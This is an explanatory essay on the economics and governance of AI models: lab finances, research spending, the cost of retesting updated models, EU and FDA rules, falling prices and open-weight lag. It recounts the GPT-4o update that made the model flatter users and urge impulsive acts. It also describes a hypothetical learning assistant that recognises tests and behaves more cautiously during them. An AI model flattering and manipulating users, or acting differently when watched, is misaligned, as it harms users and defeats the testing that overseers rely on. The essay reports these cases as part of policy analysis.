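Anthropic fits Amodei's claim much better than OpenAI does. In the first half of the year, its revenue covered its entire computing bill and left $7.3 billion, about what it spent on computing in all of 2025 ($4.4 billion in the first nine months and around $3 billion in the last three). After staff, data and marketing costs, the company made a small operating loss over the half-year.

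It managed this because serving customers took such a small part of the computing. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of the first half's $8.9 billion went on serving them, which implies a gross margin of at least 82%. The headline of Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, is consistent with this. If GPT-5 had earned a margin of 82% on the same revenue, it would have covered the original $5.3 billion of research in about four and a half months. A model's working life matters less when most of each sale is profit. (The comparison flatters Anthropic if its figure leaves out free users.)

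The company's position changed most in cash terms. According to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion in the first half of 2026, and $3.45 billion remained after $482 million of spending on equipment and similar items. Amodei had said that every model is profitable but the company is unprofitable every year. Measured in cash, the company was no longer unprofitable, although most of its computing still went on research.

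Neither of his two endings had happened. Anthropic was spending 3.8 times as much on computing as in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and its models kept improving. But its revenue had grown 14-fold. A company can keep retraining models without perpetual losses if its sales grow faster than its training costs, though sales are unlikely to keep growing 14-fold for long.

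The cash figure also looks better than the profit figure. It leaves out pay in shares, which reduces existing owners' stakes in the company without using any cash. It also includes interest on the money investors have put in. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash over the first nine months, or around $4.2 billion without the $2.4 billion it earned in interest. It made an operating loss of $1.3 billion over the same period, but would have made an operating profit without a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations with shares.

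The computing that Anthropic has already promised to buy raises a bigger doubt. Sacra puts these commitments at about $895 billion, much of it due after 2030. The $69.8 billion due in the twelve months from September 2026 is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Strauss and O'Reilly compare the company to an airline that must pay for its planes whether or not it fills the seats, because Anthropic typically signs for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In the third quarter, its computing costs rose 77% while revenue rose 47%, partly because it spent $5 billion on short-term capacity at high prices.

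If a rival overtook Anthropic and customers switched, Anthropic would lose the revenue quickly but still have to pay for the chips. It could use the idle chips to train a better model, which is one reason a company in trouble might spend more on research.

### What the research money buys

The accounts put all research into one line. For OpenAI's 2025 spending, Sevilla and colleagues estimated the parts:

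| Part of OpenAI's research spending, 2025 | Estimate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for research | $8.3 billion | 56% |
| Staff | $4.6 billion | 31% |
| Data, including human experts and practice environments | $1.0 billion | 7% |
| Other computing costs, such as networks | $0.6 billion | 4% |
| Offices and administration | $0.4 billion | 3% |

These figures add up to about $15 billion, about $4 billion less than the audited total, so at least one is too low. The computing figure is a likely candidate, because TechSpot reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion out of its research budget, and Microsoft mainly sells it computing.

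Only some of the computing goes on training the models that OpenAI releases, and the rest goes on experiments, abandoned runs and models that are never released. OpenAI doesn't publish the split. If it matched Olmo 3's, in which final runs took under a fifth of the GPU-hours, OpenAI's final runs would have cost about $1.5 billion in 2025 and its other research computing $6.8 billion. The split may well be different at a commercial laboratory, which trains much larger models, making each final run more expensive, but also has far more researchers trying out ideas. Even if final runs took 40% of the computing, they would have cost $3.3 billion, less than a quarter of the $15 billion.

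The large share of spending that goes to experiments weakens the idea that AI capabilities are short-lived. When a company retires a model, the weights stop earning money, but the company still knows which training recipes worked and which failed. OpenAI could build GPT-5's successors on that knowledge. An accountant who treated all research as part of the cost of one model would write off, every few months, knowledge that lasts considerably longer than the model.

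The data line also gives a rough cost for what Patel called pre-baking skills. It is about $1 billion, only a fifteenth of the research total. The computing needed to train on that data would add to that cost, by an amount nobody outside OpenAI can work out.

### How much of it is the price of staying current

Keeping a model's knowledge up to date looks cheap compared with these sums. If OpenAI refreshed its model every twelve weeks, about as often as Anthropic has moved its cutoff, at $50 million each time, it would spend around $220 million a year, or 1% of its 2025 research spending. That $50 million is ten times the figure in the earlier cost model.

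A newly pretrained model also has a later knowledge cutoff, so part of the cost of a large training run arguably counts as a cost of staying current. But the same run makes the model more capable, and there is no right way to divide its cost between the two results. Even if the full cost of every final run were counted as staying current, the total would be only about a tenth of OpenAI's estimated research spending, assuming final runs take the same share as they did for Olmo.

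Keeping up with rivals must account for much more, but it can't account for everything, at least at OpenAI. In 2025 the company spent $19.2 billion on research, while its products made a gross profit of $5.6 billion. No company would spend $19.2 billion a year just to protect $5.6 billion, so at least $13.6 billion of the spending, or 71%, was either a bet on a much larger business later or a mistake. The same argument doesn't work for Anthropic in 2026, because its gross profit was larger than its research spending. All of its research could in principle be defensive, though a company that only wanted to hold its position would be unlikely to commit to $895 billion of computing.

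Research spending that keeps existing customers is also hard to separate from spending that wins new ones, because every laboratory is doing both. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all halved their research, each might keep roughly the customers it has now.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47% in the third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this mostly to a period when its models compared less well with rivals'. He mentions that people disliked several Opus models and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also cites customers' worries about how Fable handles their data and a possible seasonal dip. Astra did not come out until September, so it can explain only part of the quarter. If it did take customers from Anthropic, it did so despite having less recent knowledge than Fable 5.1, which came out the same week. Sacra likewise describes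 companies that use both firms' models and move work between them whenever a new release does a task better.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. If the plan works, each new model may need fewer researchers, but its replacement will probably come sooner.

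## The cost of testing a model that keeps changing

Someone also has to test each new version, and the price of a training run doesn't include the testing. Test results describe one set of weights. When a developer changes the weights, the old results are still some evidence about the new version, but nobody knows how strong that evidence is until they test again. The news update to OLMo 2 7B, for example, hardly changed its average test score but lowered its common sense score by six points. A developer who relied on the old results, or looked only at the new average, would have missed the drop.

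### What developers and customers have to repeat

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company made before updating ChatGPT. Software marked the model's answers to questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding, and experienced staff talked with it. Safety tests could block a release, and for the most capable models they covered cyberattacks and biological weapons. A small number of users then tried the new version in an A/B test.

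Customers run their own checks on a new version. A law firm whose software expects dates in a certain format needs to know that the new model still returns them that way. In medicine and some other fields, an outside body may also have to approve the change.

| Check | Who does it | Can software repeat it after every small update? |
|---|---|---|
| Ability in mathematics, coding and so on | Developer | Yes |
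| Standard safety questions | Developer | Mostly |
| Experts trying to make the model misbehave | Developer and outsiders | No |
| A/B tests | Developer, with its users | Partly, if there are enough users |
| Tests of customers' own software | Customers | Partly |
| Outside approval | Regulator or certifier | No, unless it covers the change in advance |

In the earlier cost model, the best interval between $5 million refreshes that cured staleness was about six weeks. If testing adds $15 million to each refresh, the best interval doubles to twelve weeks, and the yearly cost of refreshes and remaining staleness doubles from $87 million to $173 million. Even if training then became free, the company would still refresh only about every ten weeks, at a yearly cost of $150 million. The $15 million is a guess, since companies rarely publish what they spend on testing a version. But whenever testing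 makes up most of the cost of a refresh, cheaper training saves little.

These sums leave out the customers' own testing. If 10,000 businesses each spent $1,500 of staff time checking a new version, that would come to $15 million per version, or $780 million a year with weekly releases. Fixed model names avoid much of this cost, because a customer can stay on an old version until it has time to check a new one.

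### Learning inside the rounding error

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Cell Learning* that the main cost of learning after release is "not GPU time; it is loss of certification". They point out that a released model file gradually collects a benchmark report, safety reviews, customers' tests and sometimes outside approval, all of which refer to that exact file. The usual ways of writing new knowledge into the weights produce a different file, so the evidence has to be gathered again.

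Their remedy uses rounding. Developers often release a model with each weight rounded to one of 16 levels, so each weight takes only four bits to store. Suppose the levels are 0.1 apart and the file stores one weight as 0.20. Any value between 0.15 and 0.25 would round to 0.20, so the model could run with 0.23 instead, and anyone who rounded its weights again would get the released file.

To keep each weight inside its range, the method computes it as

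running weight = stored weight + M · tanh(s · u)

Here u is the change that training is making, s is a constant and M is the distance to the edge of the range, 0.05 in this example. The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so training cannot push the weight out of the range. The running weight is 0.223 when s · u is 0.5, and 0.2498 when s · u is 3. The changes go in a separate file, and subtracting them restores the original model exactly.

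The researchers taught released models, with up to 27 billion weights, between 83% and 99% of a set of real facts. Rounding the weights restored the released file almost every time. In two runs that they pushed especially hard, one weight out of 1.4 billion moved outside its range.

But the people using the model get the 0.23, not the 0.20. Liu, Lu and colleagues say that the updated model behaves differently and that they don't claim the old validation carries over to it. Small changes to many weights can also badly damage a model. In one failed run, every weight stayed within its range, yet the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, reached about 2.1 million, compared with a normal 10 to 30 for the models they tested.

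An ordinary adapter also leaves the released file unchanged, because it is stored separately from the main weights. But the new method does less damage. In all sixteen runs that allowed a fair comparison, the model forgot less when its changes stayed within the ranges.

Successive updates also use up the room within the ranges. Over six tasks, a model with 8 billion weights kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned from each earlier task, but the amount it learned from each new task roughly halved. Its score on one test of common sense ended 13.7 points lower. To make more room, the researchers rounded the weights again after every second task, which produced a new file. A certifier would have to examine that file as a new version, so in this experiment the original file lasted for two updates.

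Nearly all of this concerns facts. The researchers think the ranges could also hold changes in behaviour, but that remains unproven. The method offers a fixed reference, an exact record of each change and a clean way to undo it, but somebody still has to test the model that customers use.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

Repeating every test may not be enough either. In the year after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, OpenAI made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, each with new post-training. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out an update that was supposed to make better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. The model became sycophantic, flattering users, encouraging their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

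OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked like an improvement. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in reinforcement learning. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the flattery.

The combined model did well in automatic tests, and the users in the A/B test liked it. None of the tests required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released it. A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped, because people often like being flattered.

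By Sunday 27 April the problem was obvious. That night OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

Much of what a company knows about a widely used model comes from its users, not from tests. An update makes some of that knowledge out of date, and no developer can replace it before release. OpenAI has added tests for flattery and said it would let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good. It concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". If that is right, lower training costs alone won't make frequent updates cheap.

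### What European law counts as a new model

The EU's AI Act places duties on whoever provides a general-purpose model, so it matters when a changed model counts as a new one with a new provider. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, explains how it interprets them in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can produce language, or images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes a "systemic risk" and adds duties such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents.

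When a provider changes its own model, the Commission treats everything from the start of the large pretraining run onwards as one model, so new post-training or a later knowledge cutoff does not create a new one. But the provider must keep its documents up to date throughout the model's life. If the model carries systemic risk, the provider must also keep assessing that risk, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before important decisions.

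Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original training. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ for any other. The new provider's documents need to cover only the modification. But if the original model carried systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to carry it too, and the new provider takes on all the duties that follow.

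Few companies will reach the one-third threshold at present, as the European Commission acknowledges. Even if regulators added together updates as small as the one to OLMo 2 (0.14% of the original tokens), a company making one every six weeks would need about 27 years to reach it.

The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its behaviour changes. The GPT-4o update almost certainly used a small fraction of the computing that went into the original model, yet it changed how the model treated people. A small firm that made the same mistake with somebody else's open-weight model would normally stay outside the provider rules. The guidelines leave some room for judgement, since the one-third threshold is only an indication and the real criterion is a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. They are also not binding, according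 to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The original provider may not hear about a modification. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that the Act doesn't require the modifier to tell the provider, although some of the provider's duties continue. It recommends licences that make modifiers report changes and allow audits.

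The main change in 2026 was enforcement. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

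The Digital Omnibus, which amends the EU AI Act, postponed the separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and education to December 2027, and those for safety components in products to August 2028. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that systems in service by those dates will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Companies therefore have a legal reason to avoid significant design changes to old systems.

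### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers ask for approval of some changes before they make them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) calls for a description of the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. The FDA reviews the plan once, along with the device. The manufacturer can then make each change in the plan without a new submission.

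For example, a company that sells software for spotting fractures in X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from a new make of scanner. It would specify the data, the retraining method and the accuracy the new version must reach before hospitals receive it.

According to King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*, a law firm's summary of the FDA's draft guidance for devices in general, a plan should contain only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. This works for regular retraining on more data of the same kind, but it works badly for a general assistant that learns from its users, because nobody can say in advance what it will learn.

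The FDA has not yet decided how to handle devices built on language models. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The FDA (2026) asked for comments in a paper published that August. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the paper notes that such devices may change when somebody updates the underlying model. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026) adds that manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying model as well as their own.

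That could be difficult, because a manufacturer that builds on another company's model doesn't decide when that model changes or disappears. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper proposes no change of policy, so the 2025 guidance remains in place for now. The paper drew more than 500 comments, and *GenAI*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, describes their advice as conflicting.

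### Test results with an expiry date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that safety testing as a whole depends on frozen weights. A government institute's report on a model remains valid because users get the same model that the institute tested. If the model learned from its users, the report would gradually stop describing the model they were using.

The argument uses the example of an imaginary coding assistant that keeps learning after release. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting such flaws. Other users object when it refuses a request, and most of them have good reasons, so it learns to refuse less often. It might also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously during them. Constant testing could make this worse if the model also learned from the tests.

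These are thought experiments, but the second is close to what happened with GPT-4o, where rewarding the model for users' approval made it too agreeable. Its weights were frozen between updates, so continuous learning was not the cause, but it would give a company less time to notice such a problem.

The Oxford proposals include limits on how far a model may drift before it needs retesting, logs of what it learned, and a separation between the parts that learn and the parts that keep it safe. Researchers might also check after every batch of updates whether the internal mechanisms behind the model's refusals are still intact. According to the article, the tools for this don't exist yet.

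The Lawfare article *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) raises a similar problem for the law. The AI Act and California's SB 53 both use the amount of computing used in training to decide which models need the strictest rules. If each customer's copy went on learning, that amount would become a worse guide to what the copy could do, and there might be as many models as customers.

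Blame would also be harder to assign. Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, imagines a developer that carefully prevents racial discrimination in its model. A software firm adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The developer knows most about the model, but the agent caused the change. Regulators could monitor every copy, but customers would lose some privacy.

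His argument applies mainly to private weights. A company that updates a single shared model, as Cursor does, remains in control of it, and there is one current version to audit.

### Small updates and automatic tests

A company that updates often can avoid much of this problem. If it tests each new version automatically before release, as Cursor does, and keeps that version frozen while customers use it, the test results apply to the model they use. A small update should also change less than a large one, so the company has fewer changes to search through if something goes wrong. It can then restore the old weights, as OpenAI did in about a day for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

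However, small losses are easy to miss. Suppose a model gets 80% of 1,000 test questions right. Two equally good versions can easily differ by two or three points by chance, though somewhat less if both answer the same questions. If every update lowered the score by 0.1 points and a new version came out every five hours, the model would lose nearly seven points in two weeks, and comparing each version with the previous one would not reveal it. The company would also have to compare each version with a fixed one from months earlier, which is cheap but works only for things it has thought of testing.

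Strict tests create the opposite problem, false alarms. If the pass mark is set so that an unchanged model fails one test in 20 by chance, a company running 20 tests on every version would get about 34 false alarms a week, and someone would have to look into them.

Automatic tests can't replace the experts who spend days trying to get dangerous help from a model. A company could test for such dangers less often and limit how much the model may change between tests, which is the Oxford idea of a limit on drift. But nobody yet knows how to measure drift in a way that reliably tracks danger.

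Reversing a bad update quickly also depends on somebody noticing the fault. OpenAI took a weekend to recognise its model's flattery, even though the flattery was conspicuous and the model had an enormous audience. A slight increase in security flaws might go unnoticed for months. By then the company would have to either discard everything the model had learned since the fault appeared or retrain it without the bad data.

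Testing costs far more when each customer has private weights. Suppose an automatic test run costs $100, because the model writes 20 million tokens at $5 per million. Testing one shared model with five new versions a day would cost $500 a day. Testing adapters for 100,000 customers, each of which learns every week, would cost $10 million a week, or $520 million a year, and no team of experts could examine 100,000 versions. The company would have to test a sample, or allow only kinds of change that it had already tested for everybody, much as the FDA's plans do.

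## What lasts when training stops or rivals catch up

A model's abilities, its knowledge and the price its owner can charge last for very different lengths of time. GPT-5 can still do everything it could when OpenAI released it in August 2025. Its knowledge of the world has aged, though search hides much of that, and newer models do the same work for far less money. OpenAI will switch it off on 11 December.

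### What a fixed level of ability costs

The price of a given AI capability erodes fastest. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates the lowest cost of reaching a given score, at dates since 2023, on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter. At that pace, it halves in a little over three months and falls about 13-fold in a year.

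*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example of falling prices. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question for an OpenAI reasoning model to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about 0.04 cents. The economist Alex Tabarrok puts the fall at roughly 725-fold in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026). That is over 80-fold a year, much faster than the average. A 2025 estimate by Epoch AI ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

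Most of the fall in the price of a given quality of AI comes from new models rather than discounts on old ones. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 listed prices for 3,208 models. Over 2025 and 2026, the price of the same model fell by about 10% a year, while the price of the same quality, from whichever model offered it, fell by about 52% a year. Owners cut the price of an ageing model slowly, so its list price is a poor guide to what it is still worth.

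Zhu's 52% is also much lower than Epoch's 92%. Roodman tracked the cheapest way to reach each score, whereas Zhu's index covers the wider market, where many customers pay more than they need to. The choice of benchmarks also matters. When Zhu excluded tests whose questions may have leaked into training data, the estimated rate of decline changed by two thirds.

Customers' bills may not fall. Zhu found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models write many more tokens. IMD, a Swiss business school, says the price of last year's AI capabilities is heading towards zero, while this year's stay expensive. It gives the example of Uber, which used up its 2026 AI budget in four months after 5,000 engineers began using a coding agent that cost $500 to $2,000 a month per engineer.

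People who only want last year's ability can buy it for less every month, so it is hardly expensive to maintain, contrary to part of the original argument. The burden falls on a company that wants to keep charging last year's price. If all its customers insisted on the cheapest equivalent, it would have to cut the price of a year-old model by 92% to keep them, whereas the earlier cost model assumed a 50% loss. In practice many customers don't switch, so 92% is closer to an upper limit.

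### How soon open models catch up

Once an open-weight model matches a closed one, any firm with enough chips can sell the same ability, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running the model. The time the best open models take to catch up with the best closed ones therefore limits how long an owner can charge more for being the only supplier.

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The average was three months in Epoch's earlier study of 2023 to October 2025. For each day, Epoch measured the time since the best closed model was last not clearly better than that day's best open model. This test is lenient because the open model only had to come out ahead in 5% of random resamplings of the scores. When Epoch required the open model's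 actual estimate to be higher, the gap grew to six months.

An owner usually has longer than that before rivals catch up, because the lag is measured from the matched model's last day at the frontier, not its release. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0 on the index. Kimi K2.5 reached 148.2 the following January, and Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 with 151.6 in April, more than eight months after GPT-5's release.

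Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) took another route, using data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, judged by the hours a skilled person would need. Mozilla put the lag at about 4.4 months. The length of task that closed models could handle doubled every 5.5 months, so in 4.4 months it grew by a factor of

2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74

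and the best closed models could therefore handle tasks 1.74 times as long. Open models were doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, the gap would close in about 11 months. That's a fragile extrapolation, and Epoch's lag had grown slightly, not shrunk.

Open models trail further in some specialised skills. The UK's AI Safety Institute found them four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure. The catalogue of studies in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a lag of about seven months in judging photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The newest estimate, and the shortest of 2026, is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93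 days behind the frontier on 3 December. It put Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind.

| Estimate | Published | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Index of many benchmarks, 2023–2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | The same index, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| UK AI Safety Institute, in Semafor | August 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 4–7 months |
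| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Earlier frontier scores | 3 months |

The true lag is probably towards the longer end. Epoch points out that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models.

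How much this hurts the owners is disputed. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think that hardly anyone did valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 when it caused a stir in January 2025, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic's sales above $65 billion a year. They describe a widespread fear that customers will settle for cheap, good-enough models, which would be disastrous for the leading companies' margins. Tabarrok thinks the threat is smaller than it looks, because the leading companies' own models also get cheaper to run at every level of performance. The price figures support this. At Epoch's rate of a 13-fold fall per year, the price of a given ability drops by 47% to 78% over the three to seven months that open models lag behind, so closed rivals have often cut most of the price before an open model arrives.

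Whether the leading developers can keep charging a premium depends on how much of the market needs the best model available. Mozilla concludes that open and closed models are both good enough for tasks of under eight hours, while closed models lead on tasks of eight to twelve hours. The premium can last if customers keep finding longer tasks to hand over. Anthropic's high gross margin in the first half of 2026 suggests that customers were still paying one, but Cloutier and colleagues date the breakout of open models to the summer, so that margin may not reflect the new competition.

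### Who stays with an old model

Customers who can leave easily do so quickly. On the OpenRouter marketplace, a developer that stopped releasing models would keep an estimated eighth of its share after a year, which means its share would halve about every four months. Most ChatGPT users also change models, because the product switches them to newer ones. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. By then GPT-4o was no longer the default and had to be picked from a menu, so the figure doesn't show how many users would have left by choice. A minority cared a great deal about keeping the model. OpenAI had first removed it in August 2025 but restored it for paying customers within days, after complaints from people who liked its warm manner.

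Businesses have more practical reasons to stay with an old model. Switching to a new one requires another round of testing, and some firms have paid to fine-tune the old one. Google still had enough customers on Gemini 2.5 to keep it running more than a year after its release. Keeping an old model also does no harm in a job it already does well, such as sorting incoming emails by department.

Many customers also choose models that were never the best. Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for others, handles over 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues, twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. This shows heavy demand for models some way behind the frontier. It doesn't show that Fireworks is the larger business today, because the two figures are months apart in a fast-growing market.

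No public data set follows the same customers from model to model for years. The OpenRouter estimate of how long customers keep using a model is probably the shortest for any large group, because its customers can switch so easily. Customers who keep a model longest often stop because the company retires it.

### Keeping a model running

A model's weights don't wear out. Disks fail, but the owner can keep several copies and check that they are still identical. Kimi K2's 1.04 trillion weights take up about 520 gigabytes at four bits each, which fits on an ordinary hard disk.

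Using the file costs more. Eight Nvidia H200 chips would hold the rounded weights and leave plenty of memory for requests. At the earlier rental price of $4 an hour each, they would cost $32 an hour, or about $280,000 a year. A new frontier model costs $0.5 billion in the earlier cost model, enough to rent those chips for almost 1,800 years. A popular model needs many more chips, which its customers pay for.

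Someone also has to maintain the model. Chips break, and within a few years the owner will probably want to move it to newer ones. The software that runs it needs security fixes, and engineers have to make sure that each new version still supports the model's old design. This work involves no training and is similar to what a bank does to keep a forty-year-old payments program running.

The owner must also be willing to serve the model. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases to the public for at least as long as the company exists. This protects the models' abilities from permanent loss, but customers can't use a retired model that Anthropic stores and no longer serves. The commitment also doesn't cover what would happen to the weights if Anthropic failed. An open-weight model is safer in this respect because its users hold their own copies.

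Nobody can recall those copies either, so harmful abilities last just as long as useful ones. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM 5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before the fixes had reached users. Those attacks stop working once people update their browsers. But the researchers gave the model new fixes, so its skill is unlikely to depend on the 2026 versions of Firefox, and someone could try the same thing in 2028 with the same model file.

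### Two years without a new model

If every company, including open-weight developers, stopped training new models today and kept selling its current ones, Claude Fable 5.2's knowledge cutoff would be 30 months in the past in December 2028. Its writing, arithmetic and reasoning would still be as good as they are now.

Search would fill most of the gap in the model's knowledge of recent events. It would help less with changes the model didn't look up, such as a tax threshold that moved in 2027, and the resulting errors would build up for two years instead of the usual few months.

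If the rules allowed small updates, continued pretraining could fix much of the rest without adding much ability. The rules would have to cap the size of each update. An inspector who could see how much computing was used could easily check this, because the further pretraining that gave Kimi K2.5 its new skills was thousands of times larger than a news update. New post-training would be harder to police because it can probably bring large gains within weeks, as Google's quick series of Gemini Flash models suggests.

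| | No weights change | Small knowledge updates allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, arithmetic, reasoning | As in 2026 | Nearly the same |
| Published facts | Mostly current, through search | Current |
| Changes the model doesn't think to check | More errors each year | Fewer errors |
| One workplace's habits | Notes and records | Notes and records |
| Chance that a better model replaces it | None | Very small |

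If training stopped, prices would fall more slowly than they do now. The 13-fold yearly fall depends on new models that do the same work more cheaply, and at that rate a fixed ability would cost 169 times less after two years. Zhu's figure of a 10% yearly fall for the same model compounds to only about 19% over two years. The fall during a halt would probably be larger than 19%, because several firms can sell the same open-weight model and would compete to run it on better chips and software. But the gap between open and closed models would stay at its present size, and the leaders would face no new rivals.

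Their profits would improve as well. Without any research spending, OpenAI would still have lost about $1.7 billion in 2025, because marketing and administration cost more than its gross profit. Anthropic, with its much higher margin, would have made a large profit in the first half of 2026. Serving customers took less than a third of its computing then, so the same chips could have handled roughly three times as many requests.

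AI would still get more useful if training stopped for two years. Companies could improve search tools, the software that breaks a job into steps, and the notes and records that agents use, all without training a model. They could also find out which jobs the models do reliably and reorganise work accordingly. Firms that don't yet use AI could start. Since the models would stay the same, everything that customers and testers learned about their faults would remain true, which seldom happens now. Attackers would benefit too, because a trick that got past a model's safeguards would keep working until the company added a filter.

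The ability to train new models might decay faster than the models. Researchers would leave for other work, and some of what they know about making a large run succeed isn't written down. But if companies could still run small experiments, they would come out of the halt with more chips and two years of improvements to their training recipes, and the first new model could be a very large step.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

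A much smaller halt is already under way. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reported the decision, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in full. Amodei says the company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend). No incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies rarely lead one another by more than a few months.

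*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate the effect of a six-week delay to an Anthropic pretraining run. The median estimate is that dangerous capabilities would arrive two to three days later, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers can still test ideas, improve existing models by post-training and use those models to do research during the delay.

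A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished a pretraining run and would spend the weeks of delay on post-training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle if such a public statement were a cover. The estimate doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives, because even a sincere delay of one run leaves most sources of progress unaffected.

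The AI Futures Project attaches more importance to a less publicized commitment by Anthropic to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable AI. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period when AI speeds up AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Even the 60-day wait that Amodei has suggested for the whole industry would postpone it by only about four months, because researchers would keep using their best existing model, which is only slightly worse.

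These figures are forecasts, and they aren't independent of one another, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model. The model assumes that AI will do a growing share of AI research, so a delay in using new models matters more than a delay in training one. Someone who expects progress to depend mainly on ever larger pretraining runs would give the six weeks more weight.

The two sides also disagree about what a useful pause would be. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and prefers to slow it at particular points. Lifland wants companies to pause all AI research and development while governments negotiate with China, and argues for limits on the computing companies use for it. If his group's estimate is right, a pause that covers only pretraining would achieve very little.

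### A pause on training when models can learn

A pause in training is easier to define while models don't learn after release. An inspector can record a digital fingerprint of a model's file and check a year later that the company is still serving the same model. Better tools can let the model do more, but its own abilities can't grow.

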